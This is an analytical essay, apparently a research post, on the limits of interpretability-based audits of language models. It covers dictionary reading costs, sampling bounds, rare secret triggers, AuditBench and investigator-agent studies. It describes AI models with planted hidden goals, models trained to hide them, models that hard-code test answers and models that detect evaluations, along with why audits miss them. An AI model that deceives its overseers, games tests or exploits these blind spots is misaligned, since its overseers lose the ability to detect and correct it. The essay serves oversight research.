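| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
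| Features in the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | Published count |
| Pairs of those features | 450 trillion (4.5 × 10¹⁴) | Calculated from the count |
| Time to read one feature | 1 minute, or 10 | Assumption |
| Time to read one attribution graph | 1.5 hours | Midpoint of the researchers' own estimate |
| Share of graphs that give useful insight | One quarter | The researchers' rough estimate |
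| Person-year | 2,000 hours | Convention |
| Career | 40 years, or 80,000 hours | Assumption |

### One pass through a dictionary

Reading 30 million features at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years. Someone who did nothing else for a 40-year career would read 4.8 million, or 16 per cent. A team of 100 would read 12 million a year, or 40 per cent, and finish in two and a half years.

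One minute per feature is probably too little. The people who annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B by hand would have had roughly two to three and a half minutes per feature if they spent one to two hours on each graph. At that pace, the dictionary would take about 450 to 900 person-years. Ten minutes would leave time to look at a feature's connections and test it on some new sentences, but would bring the total to 2,500 person-years, or 25 years for the team of 100.

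These totals assume that one person reads each feature once. Careful software reviewers still miss a third to a half of the known defects, so an organisation might want a second reader, which would double the audit time. Two readers who each notice half of the worrying features would together notice three quarters if their mistakes were independent, but their mistakes probably wouldn't be, since both would see the same text examples.

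No individual could read the whole dictionary, but a large organisation could. At an assumed $100 an hour, spending one minute on each feature would cost $50 million, and spending ten minutes would cost $500 million. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, who helped to found Anthropic, said that having 1,000 people audit models systematically "doesn't seem entirely crazy" if the stakes were high enough. He noted that many people already work on internet security. A team of 1,000 could read the dictionary in three months at one minute per feature, or in two and a half years at ten.

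Olah's colleagues have already done this on a small scale, looking at every neuron in some image-recognition models. Those models reuse the same neuron at every position in an image, so they may have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological network. Language models also reuse the same neurons at every token position, but the count of 30 million features already allows for this because it includes each feature only once.

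Time may be a bigger problem than cost. If 100 people had started on the Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary when Anthropic described it in March 2025, they would be about two thirds finished in December 2026. Anthropic has released several newer models in that time, and each would need its own dictionary.

### Pairs of features

A list of features doesn't explain how they work together, and there are far more connections than features. Auditing 450 trillion pairs of features at one minute each would take 3.75 billion person-years. At one second each, it would still take more than 60 million person-years.

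An auditor could keep only the strongest one-millionth of the connections, but that would leave 450 million, which would take 3,750 person-years to check at one minute each. Many of them would be worthless, because even very large weights can be mere interference.

In one year, the team of 100 could read every pair among about 4,900 features, which is less than 0.02 per cent of the dictionary. The study of two-digit addition had 2,931 features, and reading their 4.3 million pairs would take 36 person-years. So a large team could check all the connections behind one narrow skill, provided it knew which features to include.

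### Graphs, prompts and tokens

At 1.5 hours per graph, one analyst reads about 1,330 graphs a year, and 100 analysts read about 133,000. Most of these would give little insight. If a successful graph takes t hours, a failed one takes u hours, and a share q of graphs succeed, the average time per understood prompt is

t + u(1 − q)/q

With q = 0.25, there are three failures for every success. If failures take as long as successes, each success requires 1.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 6 hours of work, including the failures, and the team understands about 33,000 prompts in a year. If analysts can recognise a failure within ten minutes, the time per success falls to two hours and the team understands 100,000 prompts.

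This average assumes that an analyst can drop a failed prompt and try another, but an auditor who has to explain one particular answer can't.

These numbers can be compared with the use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted 2.63 billion messages a day in June 2025 on consumer plans alone. The daily total had passed 3 billion by the time OpenAI announced 700 million weekly users, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report. A Russian report, Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), puts the number of weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion messages a day.

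In a year, the team would produce about as many graphs as ChatGPT users send messages in under three seconds. The figure for hours per graph comes from work on a Claude model, but any popular assistant gets far more messages than a team could trace.

A 1,000-token answer, or about 750 words, has 1,000 graphs, one for each token. Reading them all would take an auditor 1,500 hours, which is more than the 500 to 1,000 hours estimated for the whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview. The auditor would probably learn little from about 750 of the graphs.

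| Task | Total person-years | Share covered in one career | Share covered by 100 people in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every feature, 1 minute each | 250 | 16% | 40% |
| Read every feature, 10 minutes each | 2,500 | 1.6% | 4% |
| Read every pair of features, 1 minute each | 3.75 billion | 0.000001% | 0.000003% |
| Read one graph for each ChatGPT message in one day | 3.3 million | 0.001% | 0.003% |
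| Read a graph for every token of one 1,000-token answer | 0.75 | All | All |

Most tokens aren't worth graphing. In one test, Lindsey and colleagues hid the word "bomb" in the initials of an odd phrase and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb. The model wrote the word, began to give instructions, and refused to continue after a sentence. The researchers graphed several points in the reply. The words just after "BOMB" came mainly from copying and grammar. The graph for "BOMB" was more useful because it showed that the model had produced the letters separately and never combined them into the idea of a bomb. The graph for "However", where the refusal began, was also informative.

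If an auditor could identify 20 turning points like these in a 1,000-token answer, studying their graphs would take 30 hours. The auditor could reuse some labels from one graph to the next, since features often stay active, with similar connections, across neighbouring tokens. Choosing the tokens is difficult. "However" is an obvious choice, but an auditor could easily overlook a place where the model should have refused and didn't. Lindsey and colleagues examined such a place, just after the model had written "BOMB", but the graphs did not show why no refusal followed. They had to look separately for weakly active features and then run an experiment to support their explanation.

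### What a clean sample proves

Auditors could try to manage without full coverage by choosing prompts at random from real use, as a factory inspector tests a sample of parts. Suppose a share p of prompts leads to bad behaviour. A random prompt is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

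(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if 600 patients take a drug and none has a serious side effect, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of that side effect is 3/600, or 1 in 200. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above this bound, a sample of 600 patients with no cases would occur less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the drug has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

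Auditors also overlook things. If an analyst notices a bad case with probability s, each random prompt leads to a discovery with probability ps, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(ns)

With 133,000 clean graphs, the bound is about 1 in 44,000 if analysts notice every bad case, and about 1 in 11,000 if they notice a quarter of them. The quarter is the share of prompts on which graphs gave satisfying insight, so it is only a guess at s, the share of bad cases that analysts notice. For behaviour that a model conceals, s could be much lower. At 1 per cent, the bound would be about 1 in 440.

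These bounds are weak for a popular assistant. At 4.4 billion messages a day, a rate of 1 in 44,000 means 100,000 bad answers a day, and 1 in 11,000 means 400,000. Either rate would still be possible after 100 people had audited for a year and found nothing. Real audits have had far less time. An auditor who read 100 random graphs and found nothing could put the bound at 3 per cent of prompts, or about 12 per cent if s is a quarter.

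People can read answers much faster than graphs. At 238 words per minute, a 300-word answer takes about 76 seconds, so 100 people could read about 9.5 million answers in a year, 70 times the number of graphs they could read. If they found no bad behaviour of the kind that is obvious from the text, that would bound its rate at about 1 in 3 million. It therefore makes little sense to read graphs for a random sample of answers that people could judge from the text. Graphs are worth the time mainly when an answer looks acceptable but the auditor is suspicious of the reason behind it.

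A related calculation gives the amount by which a clean result should change an auditor's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, for example that the harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. A clean sample of n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 reduce them tenfold. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for either. But if p is 1 in 1,000, a clean result on all 520 requests multiplies the odds by only 0.77. By the same formula, even if analysts missed nothing, the 133,000 graphs could halve the odds only if p is above about 1 in 96,000.

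Kaur compared eight test suites with this limit and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur argues that such tests still have value, because when harm is fairly common, finding none in a sample is surprising and can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as one harmful answer. Below a rate of about 1 in 750, one harmful answer provides more evidence than the clean result.

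### Why rare triggers escape

A model might misbehave only when a message contains a particular phrase. If one message in a billion contains it, a random sample of 133,000 messages has about a 0.013 per cent chance of including even one. At 4.4 billion messages a day, users would still send the phrase about four times daily. Auditors would need 3 billion random graphs, or 2.25 million person-years, for a 95 per cent chance of including it. If one message in a million contained the phrase, they would still need 2,250 person-years, about as long as it would take to read the whole dictionary at ten minutes per feature.

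The frequency of the trigger phrase in past messages may also be irrelevant, because anyone who knows the phrase can use it as often as they like, including where the model can do serious damage. The rule of three gives a bound only for the kind of traffic that the auditors sampled, and that bound doesn't cover a phrase that nobody has used yet.

For the same reason, Kaur requires test prompts to be representative of those the model will receive in use, as well as numerous enough. A third condition is that good behaviour on the test must reflect a property of the model that extends beyond the test. A model that detects evaluations can break this condition. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, every result has the same cause, so a thousand clean results provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials would.

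Auditors can sometimes learn more from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer will usually seem safe when tried once, but its elicitation probability reveals the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these probabilities with extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows as a model answers more queries. A developer could also track the highest elicitation probability during deployment to see how close the model is getting to the behaviour.

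These forecasts still depend on the queries. For many risks, the authors hope that past queries resemble future ones, so that developers can build their tests from previous use. That hope would fail for a risk such as a secret trigger. They also mention the natural alternative, which is to optimise prompts to produce rare behaviours.

### Targeted search

A deliberate search can provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts if it separates dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur writes q₁ for the probability that a procedure produces a harmful result from a dangerous model, and q₀ for that probability with a safe model. A clean result, meaning one without harm, multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1 for a deliberate search, one clean result cuts the odds to a ninth. If random prompts produce harm 1 time in 1,000 from a dangerous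 model and 1 time in 2,000 from a safe one, it takes about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds as much. At 1.5 hours per graph, one graph for each of those prompts would take 3.3 person-years.

Kaur chose these probabilities for illustration. If a procedure succeeds equally often on safe and dangerous models, a clean result is no evidence either way, however high its success rate. An auditor who searches a dictionary only for deceit features has the same problem, since both kinds of model probably contain them. The auditor has to look for something that distinguishes the two, such as a deceit feature that is active when the model reports on its own work.

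When 80,000 Hours interviewed Olah in 2021, the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah called this gap the main drawback of studying circuits but was optimistic about closing it, partly because networks contain repeated patterns. For example, an image model has many copies of the same curve detector, each for a different angle. The copies connect to one another in the same way, so researchers only had to understand the pattern once, which made the circuit about 50 times simpler.

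Grouping by a factor of 50 would turn the 30 million features into 600,000 groups, which one person could read in 10,000 hours, or five person-years, at one minute per group. The groups would still form 180 billion pairs, which would take 1.5 million person-years at one minute per pair. It is also doubtful that language features simplify so neatly. Rotation is easy to define for curves, but features for words and ideas have no obvious equivalent, and the two green features in Claude looked alike but had different functions.

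Olah placed more weight on larger structures, which he compared to tissues and organs. A doctor treating a heart problem doesn't need to examine the patient's foot. An auditor worried about manipulation might find the part of a model involved in social reasoning, study that closely and ignore the part that recognises fruit. If a map of these structures reduced the dictionary to 1 per cent, the remaining 300,000 features would take two and a half person-years at one minute each, or 25 at ten minutes each. But someone has to establish that the map is right, because studying the remaining 1 per cent more closely won't reveal any part of the manipulation that happens among the features the auditor set aside.

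Some researchers argue more generally that perhaps 20 per cent of a model's circuits account for 80 per cent of what it does. They expect deception to require coordination across much of the network, so they think auditors who understood the main circuits would have a good chance of noticing it. If the same proportion held for features, the most important 20 per cent would number 6 million, and reading them at one minute each would take 50 person-years.

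The weakness of this argument is its measure of work, which is usually the contribution to predicting the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. Suppose a circuit matters on only one token in a million and improves the prediction there by a large amount, 10 bits. On average it contributes 0.00001 bits per token. A ranking by average contribution would put it near the bottom, even if that one token decided whether the model sabotaged a piece of code. Deception may well involve many parts of a network, but the same parts could do ordinary work the rest of the time.

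The model that Anthropic trained to exploit flaws in reward models is better evidence for targeted search, because the researchers both found the lead and tested it. One feature for those flaws was active in all 100 assistant dialogues that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Five more features that seemed related were active in 100, 19, 68, 92 and 100 per cent of the dialogues. Without the chat format, none of the five was active on more than 3 per cent of the same messages.

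An auditor could have seen these features without finding a special prompt. Even the feature that was active in 19 per cent of dialogues would have about a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 15 random dialogues. A computer can also compare the activity of every feature with and without the chat format, so that people read only the features that differ. If this left 10,000 features, one analyst could read them in 167 hours at a minute each. Reading the full dictionary of 10 million at the same rate would take 83 person-years.

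A full pass might even have been less effective. The text examples for the five additional features were harder to interpret than those for the main one, so an analyst could have spent the allotted minute on each of the five without noticing that it mattered. The features' consistent activity in assistant dialogues was a much better clue than their text examples.

The researchers then tested the same features on other behaviours. When someone asked the hidden-goal model about top law schools, it listed them and then changed the subject. In 50 samples, 42 per cent of the endings advised the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes, and 56 per cent encouraged voting. Reward models supposedly favour both habits. Inhibiting the flaw-related features reduced these figures to 6 per cent and zero, respectively. It also changed the model's soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables, even though the features'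 path in the graph for that prompt was weak. An auditor who already suspects a feature can therefore learn something by testing it on a prompt whose graph would have been a poor place to start.

Lindsey and colleagues think inspecting features tied to assistant dialogues could be a promising way to audit a model's most ingrained characteristics. This goal was unusually ingrained, since the model represented it in every conversation. A goal that depends on a rare phrase might not show up in ordinary dialogues, and the comparison would miss it for the same reason random sampling does.

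The team also had the advantage of knowing which goal Anthropic had implanted. Training had included documents about a fictional study of the reward-model flaws, and the main feature was easy to label because it was active almost only on text about the study or the flaws. If a model developed a goal by accident, there might be no documents describing it, and the relevant feature could be as hard to read as the other five.

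### When a search finds nothing

Lindsey and colleagues write that auditors may "get lucky" and catch a problem, as their own team did, but that failing to find one would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

How much a clean audit should reassure people depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose auditors start with a 10 per cent belief that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and their search would find such a goal with probability d. If the search never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has such a goal by 1 − d. The auditors' belief then falls to 7.7 per cent if d is 0.25, and to 1.1 per cent if d is 0.9. Readers can't work out d from the number of hours or features in an audit report, because a long search in the wrong place may have almost no chance of success.

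Repeating the search would help if the attempts were independent. Eight independent searches with d at 0.25 would together do as well as one at 0.9, because 0.75⁸ is about 0.1. But auditors who use the same dictionary share its gaps. If the relevant feature is missing in a share m of cases, k searches multiply the odds by

m + (1 − m)(1 − d)ᵏ

where d now applies only to the cases in which the feature exists. However large k becomes, the result never falls below m. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary lacked features for about 40 per cent of London boroughs. If it lacked 40 per cent of dangerous goals as well, which is purely an illustration, a clean search could reduce the auditors' 10 per cent belief to about 4 per cent at best. That limit would hold whether they spent 100 hours or all 250 person-years.

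Confirming a problem gives much stronger evidence than finding none. If a procedure would wrongly report a harmful capability 1 per cent of the time, Kaur calculates that a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has it by 100. Targeted search is therefore more useful to an auditor who wants to catch problems than to one who has to certify that there are none.

Olah described something like this as a fallback in case full understanding proved impossible. Auditors would have some chance of catching each problem, and a developer who learned that a model was bad could start again. The problems caught over several generations of models would also give a rough idea of how common such problems are. The approach depends on developers changing whatever caused the problem. If they just retrained each model until the search found nothing, they might select models whose problems the search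 can't detect.

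## Controlled tests of auditing with interpretability tools

No one can measure how likely an audit of a released model is to find a problem, because no one knows which problems the model has. Researchers can approximate this by planting a behaviour in a model, giving an auditor a fixed budget and counting how often the auditor identifies the behaviour. If they run the test with and without access to the model's internals, they can estimate how much the access helps.

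### AuditBench

AuditBench is the largest test of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in the role of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They trained each of 14 behaviours into it in four ways, producing 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, while others depend on the context. For example, some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally.

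The team implanted each behaviour by training a model on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving this way. The document-trained models then confessed on about half of the test prompts, which would have made the audits too easy, so the team also trained the models not to confess. One method trained them to imitate answers without confessions, and a stronger one, KTO, also penalised confessions.

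The auditor is an AI agent that uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It chats with the target, uses any extra tool the team provides, and stops after writing 25,000 tokens, or about 19,000 words. It then submits ten guesses and succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits of each target model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 audits in total.

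The three best tools don't look inside the model:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it provides | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The model's continuations of raw text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Messages the model writes in the user's place, in batches | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Replies whose first words the tool has chosen, in batches | 51.6% |
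| The same three tools without scaffolding | One prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The 50 most worrying conversations from an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Replies with the model's internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

In a scaffolded tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the answers at once. The token limit counts only what the agent writes, not the answers it reads. A hundred answers of the maximum length come to about 9,600 words, which would take a person 40 minutes to read at 238 words per minute. Part of the scaffolded tools' advantage therefore comes from extra searching that the limit doesn't count. But the limit didn't count the SAE output the agent read either, and the agent still gained little from it.

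Five of the tools use the model's internals. They are SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens, which converts activity at an intermediate layer into predicted words, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these five tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, success stayed at about 34 per cent. On models with KTO training, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

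Scaffolded text completion did much better on the document-trained models, scoring 86.6 per cent after the weaker training and 82.6 per cent after KTO. On conversation-trained models after KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. No one knows which of these models most resembles a future system with a real hidden goal, so an auditor should be wary of a tool that works on only one kind.

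SAEs did help the agent audit one of the models that express scepticism when discussing specific laws on AI. In this document-trained version, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The team had run the model on 50 general prompts, taken the 50 most active features at each token, and used Haiku to discard syntax features, as well as tokens whose features had no common theme. Some of the remaining features were about AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked about AI policy until it found the bias, a targeted search like the one on the hidden-goal model. The agent still did better with scaffolded prefilling, which found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits.

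### Useful evidence that the agent missed

The team also tested the tools without the agent by having a language model check whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the agent.

In two thirds of the audits that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often called a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. Scaffolding helped because it ran many prompts without the agent having to think of them.

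A tool can also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. Half of these audits tested ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made some models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

The agent could look at relevant evidence and miss what it meant. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE output for one of them included a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is an obvious clue to someone who knows the model cheats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Having a judge who already knows the model's behavior check a tool's output therefore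 overstates how much the tool would help an auditor.

Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than today's best models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less scaffolding. Human auditors may also be better than the agent at noticing what matters. But they would have to read the output themselves, and the team found raw output from inside the model too long and noisy even for the agent.

The success rates cannot be used directly as the probability that an audit would find a dangerous goal. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent always submits ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Agents also get no credit for finding other faults in a model. For example, a fifth of 11,060 transcripts from early audits contained an unplanned fault, in which the model continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. The cause was a mistake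 in the KTO training data, which the team corrected before repeating the experiments. AuditBench is good evidence about which tool adds most for a given effort, but a high score doesn't mean that an audit of a frontier model would be complete.

### One search or many

In July 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on the model that exploits flaws in reward models. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. Three of four human teams had found the model's hidden goal in an earlier contest. A person can attempt this audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh as often as researchers like.

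The agent found the goal in 13 per cent of single runs under realistic conditions. It tended to settle on an early idea and spend the rest of the run on it. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Individual agents could still go wrong early, but in different ways, so one agent's lead could correct another's mistake.

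The improvement took a lot of extra effort. If runs were independent and someone could always recognise the right answer, four would achieve about the same result, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is about 0.43. If Anthropic pooled more than four, some of the extra effort was wasted, perhaps because the runs shared mistakes or because the outer agent overlooked correct findings. Still, when each search is short, starting several from scratch looks like a better use of effort than extending one. Human auditors could try this by working separately for the first day and then comparing notes.

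More time for one search helps some agents. *how good are slop vestigators* tests AI agents that investigate an incident involving a swarm of AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 per cent with 10 minutes, 38.8 per cent with 30 minutes and 48.6 per cent with two hours, so twelve times as much time less than doubled its score. Two other models did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes.

Broad searches also produce more material that someone has to combine. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts. In the blind test with three saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues found that the automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one, and the human auditor's reading exposed the other two. Summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly,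 but this evidence was lost when the automated auditor combined thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour.

Anthropic considers interpretability tools and training-data search key to its agent's success, which seems to contradict the AuditBench results. How the models were trained may explain the difference. The developers of the hidden-goal model used invented documents to train it, and on AuditBench the internal tools helped most with models trained this way. Anthropic had also used the hidden-goal model while developing the agent, so the agent may score below 42 per cent on an unfamiliar model.

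### Predictions about changed prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that models already had instead of planting it. They tested whether evidence from the models' internals helped an agent predict what would change that behaviour.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns numbers from min to max + min − 1, so randomNum(10, 2) gives 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which showed that the original names had caused it.

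The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find such behaviours, mostly in real conversations, and to run about 10 to 15 experiments on each. The team turned the experiments into claims that a specific edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved by at most 15. Filtering out vague and unreliable cases left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

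A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it was given only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues scored the estimates by the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

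| Evidence available to the predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and SAE features | 0.812 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |

The natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the model's activity at a chosen token. None of the tools improved on the conversation alone, even when the team varied the number of calls from two to ten and, for the two tools that read individual tokens, the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in score never exceeded +0.004 and was never clearly different from zero. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

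Each tool changed between 8 and 16 per cent of Opus's answers, so Opus did use the evidence. But the changes were usually towards answering that the edit wouldn't matter. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. A language model found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma filled in a channel name the user hadn't mentioned, "xqc", by copying a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that removing the default would have no effect. Opus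 had answered correctly without the descriptions.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that planted behaviours make these tools look better than they are. Training on a narrow set of examples leaves unusual activity unrelated to the prompt. With a model trained to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the conversation. Natural behaviours often have an ordinary cause in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so nothing looks out of place. A dangerous goal that developed gradually throughout training might also leave fewer traces than the goals in AuditBench.

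The experiment is limited to behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, and for those an auditor can just make the edit. An investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, roughly the cost of a minute of an analyst's time at $100 an hour, plus the cost of running Gemma. Internal evidence would be most valuable where no such edit exists, for instance if a model behaves well because it silently recognises a test, but failure on the easier cases is still a bad sign for these harder ones.

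None of these tools traces causes through the model, either. The edges of an attribution graph are the kind of link the descriptions lacked, and Karvonen and colleagues mention access to circuits as a possible remedy. Neither their study nor AuditBench included attribution graphs, so neither shows whether it would be worth spending one to two hours on one.

Researchers often defend interpretability tools as a source of ideas that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. When an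 auditor has already noticed an odd behaviour, asking a language model for possible causes may therefore take less effort than starting with an interpretability tool.

### Tests with human readers

Language models may use explanations differently from people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how a model that predicts another model's answers can bypass the explanation it receives, and Opus scored 0.814 without an explanation. People might gain more from explanations because they start from a lower baseline, but studies of people are hard to run at a large scale.

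The most relevant experiments on explanation size are old and used far simpler systems. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to apply short sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so participants had to rely on the explanation rather than prior knowledge. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of new concepts, and how often terms were repeated. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing a fact would change it. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did.

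*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) measured how the complexity of an explanation affects response time. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, and each new concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time instead of defining a name for it. Accuracy changed little, because people mostly took longer over harder explanations.

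In an audit with a fixed number of hours, slower reading means lower coverage. If each of the roughly 585 features in a pruned graph of Gemma-2-2B took a reader as long as a new concept in these puzzles, reading the finished labels once would take 45 to 82 minutes, not counting any text examples. This estimate extrapolates far beyond a few lines of rules, and a reader who had to keep hundreds of features in mind would probably slow down further.

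Longer explanations can also make people less accurate. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), researchers showed people a model that predicted apartment prices from either two facts or eight. Both versions made the same predictions for every apartment in the experiment, so only the explanation differed. Lage and colleagues summarise the result as people predicting a model's output less accurately when its explanation is longer.

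Recent studies are small, and few measure the effect of length directly. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) had 51 to 54 participants in each group. Participants took 10.1 minutes on average with the explanation alone, 15.7 minutes when it came with a statement of what it did and didn't cover, and 16.2 minutes with a conversational guide. Similar statements would be useful on feature labels, which are often too broad, but they could reduce the number of labels an auditor reviews in a given time by a third.

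Participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used heatmap explanations to predict how a model would classify a series of measurements over time. Making the heatmaps moderately less correct worsened participants' predictions, but even fully correct heatmaps did not ensure accurate predictions.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science undergraduates spent about an hour with plain-language explanations of circuit traces and two other analyses, then answered three multiple-choice questions on each analysis. Students with more experience with language models did not score significantly higher (correlation 0.30, p = 0.23), but 18 people are too few to rule out a real advantage. The questions tested whether the students understood the explanations, which is easier than finding a behaviour that nobody has pointed out.

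## Tests of automated labelling

Reading 30 million features at a minute each would take 250 person-years. A language model can write a short label for each one for about $6,000. Researchers have also had language models sort the features in attribution graphs and pick out the graphs most worth a person's time. The number of analyst-hours saved depends on how often the labels are wrong and whether anyone can tell which ones are.

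### Labelling single features

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe what has become the standard pipeline:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short snippets with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
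3. Give the resulting label to a second model, the scorer, and test whether it can predict the feature's activity on other snippets.

The third step has several versions. In detection, the scorer judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, some tokens are already marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are right. In simulation, the oldest and most expensive version, the scorer predicts the feature's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity.

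Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate the labels of 81 features against snippets of text. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean the same order), followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Scores like these can separate a good batch of labels from a bad one, but people would still disagree with many individual scores.

Checking labels cost about 60 times as much as writing them when Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, did both. Writing the labels cost $200 per million features, while checking them by fuzzing and detection cost about $12,600. Prices had still fallen sharply from earlier methods. In 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 to $8,500, compared with about $200,000 before.

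Other pipelines vary in price. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares ordinary labels with labels in a structured pattern language. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has a model revise each label four times after testing it on new sentences. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) labels and scores only the features that matter most to a prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring.

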